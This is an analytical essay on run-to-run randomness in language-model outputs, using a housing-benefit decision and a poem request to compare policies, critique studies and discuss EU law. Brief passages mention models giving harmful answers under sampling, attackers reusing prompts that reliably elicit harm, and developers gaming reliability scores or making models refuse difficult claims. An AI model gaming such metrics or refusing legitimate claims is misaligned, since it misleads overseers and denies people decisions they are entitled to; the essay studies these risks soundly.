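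In tests on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, this method's forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. But 10,000 attempts can't measure a probability much below 1 in 10,000, so the method's accuracy for rarer failures is unknown. A beta distribution also gives almost every request some chance of failure, so the forecast approaches 100% as k grows, even if some requests would never produce a harmful answer. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that more data would not correct the forecast if the true probabilities don't follow a beta distribution.

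## Should models be required to tolerate their own randomness?

Measuring how often a model's results change does not settle how much change people should accept. Engineers and researchers have proposed four policies: remove the randomness, limit its effect on results, report the variation and let the user decide how to handle it, or preserve the variation because it is useful. Two cases help compare them. In the first, a public agency uses a model to decide whether people qualify for a housing benefit, and the model approves one claim in 60% of runs. In the second, someone asks a chatbot for a poem about rain.

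### Remove the randomness

In the conclusion of its post on rounding, Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers can find and fix the causes of small numerical differences, and should do so rather than tolerate them. It calls it "defeatism" to ignore these differences because language models are probabilistic anyway, for example by widening the margin of error on a failing test or assuming that a gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities can't be a real bug.

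Reproducible outputs help engineers detect faults. If the same request always produces the same output, a changed output means that something in the system has changed, such as a library or a setting. If outputs vary anyway, engineers can miss a real fault among the harmless differences.

The proposal is limited, because the lab's kernels remove only the differences due to rounding. They leave the variation that comes from sampling words, which the lab finds unsurprising in ChatGPT's answers. A chatbot using the kernels could still write a different poem for every request by taking a new seed each time, and its developers could reproduce any of those poems from the seed. The main drawback is slower output. For the housing claim, the kernels would let an appeals officer reproduce the original decision exactly, but about 40% of the possible seeds would still lead to a refusal.

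Flight software follows a stricter version of this policy. In their survey of safety-critical industries, Rabanser and colleagues report that DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, requires deterministic behavior and extensive testing for consistent outputs. Railway signaling standards also require predictable behavior, to prevent conflicting train movements. In these fields, high variance is a problem even when average performance is acceptable.

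Flight software engineers start from written requirements for what the program must do. If a repeatable program passes a test, it will keep giving the right output in that situation. Nobody has written such requirements for everything that people might ask a language model, so repeatability alone guarantees much less for a model.

### Limit its effect on results

Rabanser and colleagues would accept some randomness in AI agents but limit its effect on results. They suggest that an organization could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production. A strict consistency threshold would exclude many current agents, since outcome consistency was low for all 15 models they tested.

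They also recommend that requirements be stricter for more autonomous agents. An inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying if a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect, but it becomes a failure if the agent acts alone. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The recommendation includes no numerical thresholds.

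Requirements would also depend on the agent's purpose. Consistency is essential for an agent that writes code in an automated pipeline, but a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time. An agent writing a poem would therefore need no minimum consistency. It would still have to meet safety requirements. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because averaging could hide rare catastrophic failures.

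The housing claim would fail almost any threshold, because a 60% approval rate gives an outcome consistency of only 0.04. But human review may protect the claimant less than the argument about autonomy suggests. An officer who sees a single recommendation to refuse can't know that most other runs would have approved. If the officer corrects a quarter of the wrong refusals, a qualifying claimant's chance of refusal falls only from 40% to 30%. The officer could catch more of these errors if the agency ran the model several times and showed where the runs disagreed.

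Organizations and the people they serve may also want different kinds of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks as far more manageable than one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. That is true for an organization, which can find the tasks the agent fails and give them to someone else. But if it doesn't find them, people whose claims fall in the other 40% will get the wrong decision every time they apply, whereas the unpredictable agent would give them a 60% chance of the right decision each time.

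### Report the variation

A third policy would require developers only to measure the variation and publish it. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* makes a statistical case for something similar. Rabanser and colleagues hope that developers will report reliability alongside accuracy, which would give regulators concrete criteria to audit. OpenAI has offered a limited form of disclosure. According to Joshi and colleagues, it lets developers who use its models set a seed and returns a "fingerprint" that helps them notice changes in its systems, but it promises only "mostly consistent" behavior.

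Reporting flip rates avoids having to choose one threshold for every use. A buyer who wants a model to write poems can ignore the rates, while an agency that decides claims can use them to compare suppliers. But a claimant can learn very little from an average. Suppose the agency decides 100,000 claims, of which 97,000 would have the same outcome in every run and 3,000 each have a 50% chance of approval. A second run would change about 1,500 decisions, so the agency could truthfully report a flip rate of 1.5% without any of the 3,000 people learning that chance had decided their claim.

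Reporting each claim separately would be more useful. If a claimant was denied and the agency told them that six of ten runs had favored approval, they would have a reason to ask for a review.

### Preserve the variation

Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model represents a probability distribution over answers, so allowing only one answer per prompt hides much of what the model can do and how uncertain it is. They accept determinism for debugging, checking that an update has not broken anything, and some reinforcement learning, but object to making it the default for deployment and evaluation.

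In its place they propose two goals. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of outputs stay stable. Semantic stability means that safety, constraints and rough meaning stay the same even though the wording varies. The second goal is a form of tolerance. A system that approves the housing claim in 60% of runs this month and 60% next month meets the first goal but not the second, because approval and refusal mean different things. A system that writes a new poem about rain for each request can meet both. So they are not defending random decisions about benefits, even though the paper's title includes the claim that deterministic inference "kills".

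Most of its experiments compare one greedy answer with several sampled answers:

- On four language-understanding tasks, the researchers reworded the questions and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. GPT-4o kept 87% to 93% with a majority vote over ten samples and 75% to 84% with greedy decoding.
- On reviews and online comments that models had to classify by sentiment or sarcasm, a vote over 16 samples beat greedy decoding by 8 to 22 percentage points for most models.
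- On reasoning problems, they compared the greedy answer with 16 samples and counted a problem as solved if any sample was right.
- On harmful requests, they counted a failure if any of eight samples was harmful.

The random method also gets more attempts in these comparisons, so they don't isolate the effect of randomness. That would require comparing one greedy answer with one sampled answer. Counting a question as solved if any sample is correct is especially generous on yes-or-no questions, which made up one of the three reasoning benchmarks, because 16 random guesses would almost always include the correct answer.

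The voting results are also compatible with deterministic inference as Thinking Machines Lab uses the term. With fixed seeds and batch-invariant kernels, a server could draw the same ten samples and reach the same majority every time. Joshi and colleagues treat greedy decoding as the kind of determinism the lab advocates, but the lab also used its kernels in reinforcement learning, where the model has to sample varied answers. The experiments therefore support using randomness inside a system, which is different from giving users random results.

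The paper overstates what voting can do when it claims that voting can bring accuracy close to 100% if a single sample is right between 30% and 70% of the time. With only two labels, as in the sarcasm task, voting pushes accuracy toward 0% by the paper's own formula if a single sample is right less than half the time.

### How much of the evidence is real?

It is unclear how many of the paper's results come from actual model runs. The main reasoning table's caption refers to "simulated values", the main safety table's caption includes the phrase "In our simulations", and a graph of accuracy against the number of samples is marked as a placeholder. The list of tested models includes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 3, but Meta released that generation with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

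Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill solved 67% of reasoning problems by greedy decoding and 82% with 16 sampled attempts. Sampling must therefore have solved at least 15 of the 33 problems per 100 that greedy decoding missed, or about 45%. The table gives 31%. Averaging over three benchmarks could produce a small discrepancy, but not one this large if the gains on each benchmark were as similar as the paper reports.

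The safety results raise a different problem. The table shows five of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful with greedy decoding | Harmful in any of eight samples | Difference | Share of failures missed by greedy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 45% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27 points | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 81% |
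| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 89% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that more of the risk is hidden in stronger models. The hidden share in the last column rises mainly because greedy failures become rare. From Mistral onward, the difference hardly changes while the total number of failures falls by almost half, so the table does not show that stronger models have more hidden failures. Elsewhere the paper describes DeepSeek-R1-Distill as high-risk even in single runs, which doesn't fit its greedy failure rate of 3%.

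The general warning is still sound, because Angell and colleagues found much larger gaps between greedy and sampled answers in real tests. Anyone who plans to deploy a model with sampling should test it with sampling. Joshi and colleagues also point out that determinism carries a risk, because once an attacker finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer, the same prompt will work every time. Random sampling gives only limited protection, since the attacker can usually try again.

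### A fixed seed leaves the decision arbitrary

An agency could make its housing decisions repeatable by using the same seed, say 7, and fixed arithmetic for every run. If seed 7 leads to approval for a claimant, every rerun of the case will too. But the same model might have refused the claimant with seed 8, and nothing about the claimant or the law makes 7 a better choice than 8.

The model gives one answer to this claim 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, so two runs with independent seeds agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). This agreement rate is the model's tolerance of its own randomness on the claim. Two runs that both use seed 7 always agree, but only because they share the same random draw.

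The arbitrariness returns when something small changes. If a claimant describes the same circumstances in different words, the model's probabilities shift slightly, and the same random numbers can then produce different output and a different decision. Two people with equivalent claims could therefore get opposite results even if the model used seed 7 for both.

Letting officials choose the seed freely also allows abuse. An official who wanted to refuse this claim could try ten seeds, with a 99.4% chance of getting at least one refusal, and then present a refusal as the system's repeatable decision. The agency could prevent this by committing to a rule for choosing seeds before it receives any claims, and by recording every run.

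Fixed seeds are still worth using because they let an auditor reconstruct what happened, but a test of tolerance has to vary the seed. An agency could test the model with many seeds, then use one recorded seed for each official decision. It could then repeat any decision and have some assurance that the choice of seed rarely matters.

### Rewarding constant mistakes

A rule that required only stability would favor some very bad systems. Suppose 700 of 1,000 claimants qualify for the benefit. The first system refuses everyone, so it is right on 30% of claims and has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. The second is right 95% of the time on every claim, which gives an outcome consistency of 0.81. If the rule required at least 0.9, the agency would have to choose the first system.

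Developers could also meet such a rule in ways that make a model worse, such as training it to repeat its most common answer, right or wrong, or making it refuse any claim that is difficult for it. Rabanser and colleagues warn in their impact statement that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. They add that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated and still pursue goals its user never intended.

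Requiring a minimum accuracy helps, but a single overall figure isn't enough. If 95% of claimants qualify, a system that approves everyone is right 95% of the time, and its decisions never vary. A useful rule would set separate limits for wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. It could also set them for different groups of claims, since a system might be accurate overall and still refuse every claim of an uncommon kind.

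### Like cases and lotteries

The main argument from fairness is that similar cases should get the same decision. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five runs. A customer who is refused a refund that another customer got in the same circumstances has a fair complaint, even if the airline's average decision is reasonable. The agency has at least as strong a duty to treat its claimants consistently, because anyone who meets the conditions of a benefit is normally entitled to it.

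Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that when there isn't enough of a good for everyone with a claim to it, fair allocation often requires chance. If 200 equally needy families apply for 50 apartments, any deterministic ranking has to separate them by something that doesn't matter, such as a tiny difference in a score. A lottery gives each family a 25% chance. This treats like cases alike in one sense, because equal claims get equal chances even though the results differ.

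Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision is more serious when many institutions use the same system. If five landlords use one deterministic model that wrongly rejects a tenant, all five will turn that person away. If each landlord instead made an independent error 20% of the time, the chance of five wrongful rejections would be about 1 in 3,000. The total number of errors could be the same in both cases, but with independent errors hardly anyone would be rejected by all five landlords.

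Defenders of consistent decisions can object that a lottery ignores differences in need. This is a good objection to equal odds, but a weighted lottery can answer it by giving stronger claims better odds. A harder objection is that some families will still lose to others with weaker claims, which a reliable ranking would have avoided. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest when claims are nearly equal or nobody can rank them reliably.

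Neither argument justifies leaving the choice to a language model's internal randomness. The odds in a fair lottery reflect the strength of people's claims, and the organizers can publish those odds in advance. A model's odds can depend on an early word in its reasoning or on the phrasing of an application. People who know the system is random can also apply repeatedly. A family with a 25% chance per attempt raises its chance to 58% by applying three times. An agency that wants a lottery can use the model to assess eligibility as consistently as possible and then hold a separate, public draw.

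### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including its use by public authorities to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The housing system would therefore have to meet Article 15's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Asking a general chatbot for a poem would not make the chatbot high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This most naturally means that their overall performance must not deteriorate. A system that decided 90% of claims correctly every month could satisfy this wording, even if rerunning it changed which claims it got wrong.

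A later paragraph is more relevant to internal randomness because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system" or its environment. A regulator could argue that opposite decisions on the same claim are inconsistencies within the system. But the article doesn't mention repeated runs, set a permitted flip rate or require identical outputs. It requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but doesn't explicitly require them to declare how much results vary between runs.

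These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as benefit decisions, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

More exact requirements could come from harmonized standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting at the European Commission's request. A system that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A standard on accuracy and robustness would therefore be a natural place to specify repeated runs.

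Courts may already hold a company responsible for a single wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. Showing that the chatbot usually gave the right answer would hardly help a company in such a case, since the customer relied on the answer he received.

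### What aviation adds

Aviation combines deterministic software with limits on how often serious failures may occur. Certification ranks failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and permits fewer of the more serious ones. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Testing alone can't show that an aircraft meets this target. Under the 3/p rule for failure-free tests, the test would require about three billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Certification therefore also depends on how engineers design and check the system. A similar limit for an AI agent would require comparable evidence about how the agent works, which is difficult to obtain for a large neural network.

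Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues also explain why this definition doesn't transfer directly to agents. To calculate the probability, engineers need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will run under. All three are unclear for general-purpose agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and users may ask it to do things that no evaluator anticipated.

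An agency that decides one kind of claim can answer these questions much more easily. It knows which decisions are possible, has files from past cases, and can control the software. A requirement for that use is therefore more practical than a general rule that all language models must be stable.

### Writing a requirement that someone can test

A testable requirement must specify the level of agreement, the source of randomness, the number of runs, the permitted failure rate and the minimum accuracy. The table gives an example for each case, with illustrative numbers. An agency would have to choose its own numbers based on the harm that errors cause.

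| | Housing decision | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| Level of agreement | Same decision and same amount of money; the wording of the letter may vary | Any text that keeps to the requested subject and contains no abuse |
| Source of randomness | Different seeds, server loads and types of GPU, with the case file unchanged | Different seeds |
| Number of runs | Two runs of each of 299 randomly chosen past claims, with no changed decisions | One run of each of 2,995 randomly chosen requests, with no failures |
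| Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Decisions change in more than 1% of repeated runs | More than 1 poem in 1,000 is abusive or off the subject |
| Minimum accuracy | At most 2% wrongful refusals and 2% wrongful approvals, checked against expert decisions | No single right answer |

The source of randomness matters because a system can pass a test of one source and fail a test of another. A model with a fixed seed will pass any test that reuses the seed, so the evaluator needs to control the seed. The evaluator also has to keep the case file and model version the same. If developers add noise to hinder attackers, training the model to tolerate that noise weakens the defense.

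The requirement should also specify whether it limits the average flip rate or the flip rate of each decision. An average of 1% could mean that 2% of claims are decided by what amounts to a fair coin toss, and the test on 299 past claims can't identify which future claims those will be. The agency could therefore run every new claim five times and send it to an officer unless all five decisions agree.

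The model could be run five times on each claim, with an officer deciding whenever the five decisions disagree. This would send an officer 94% of the claims that the model is equally likely to approve or reject, but only 41% of those on which it gives the same decision nine times out of ten. A claim that the model approves in 60% of runs would have a 91% chance of going to an officer. The method would take about five times as much computing power, and it would miss any error that the model makes every time.
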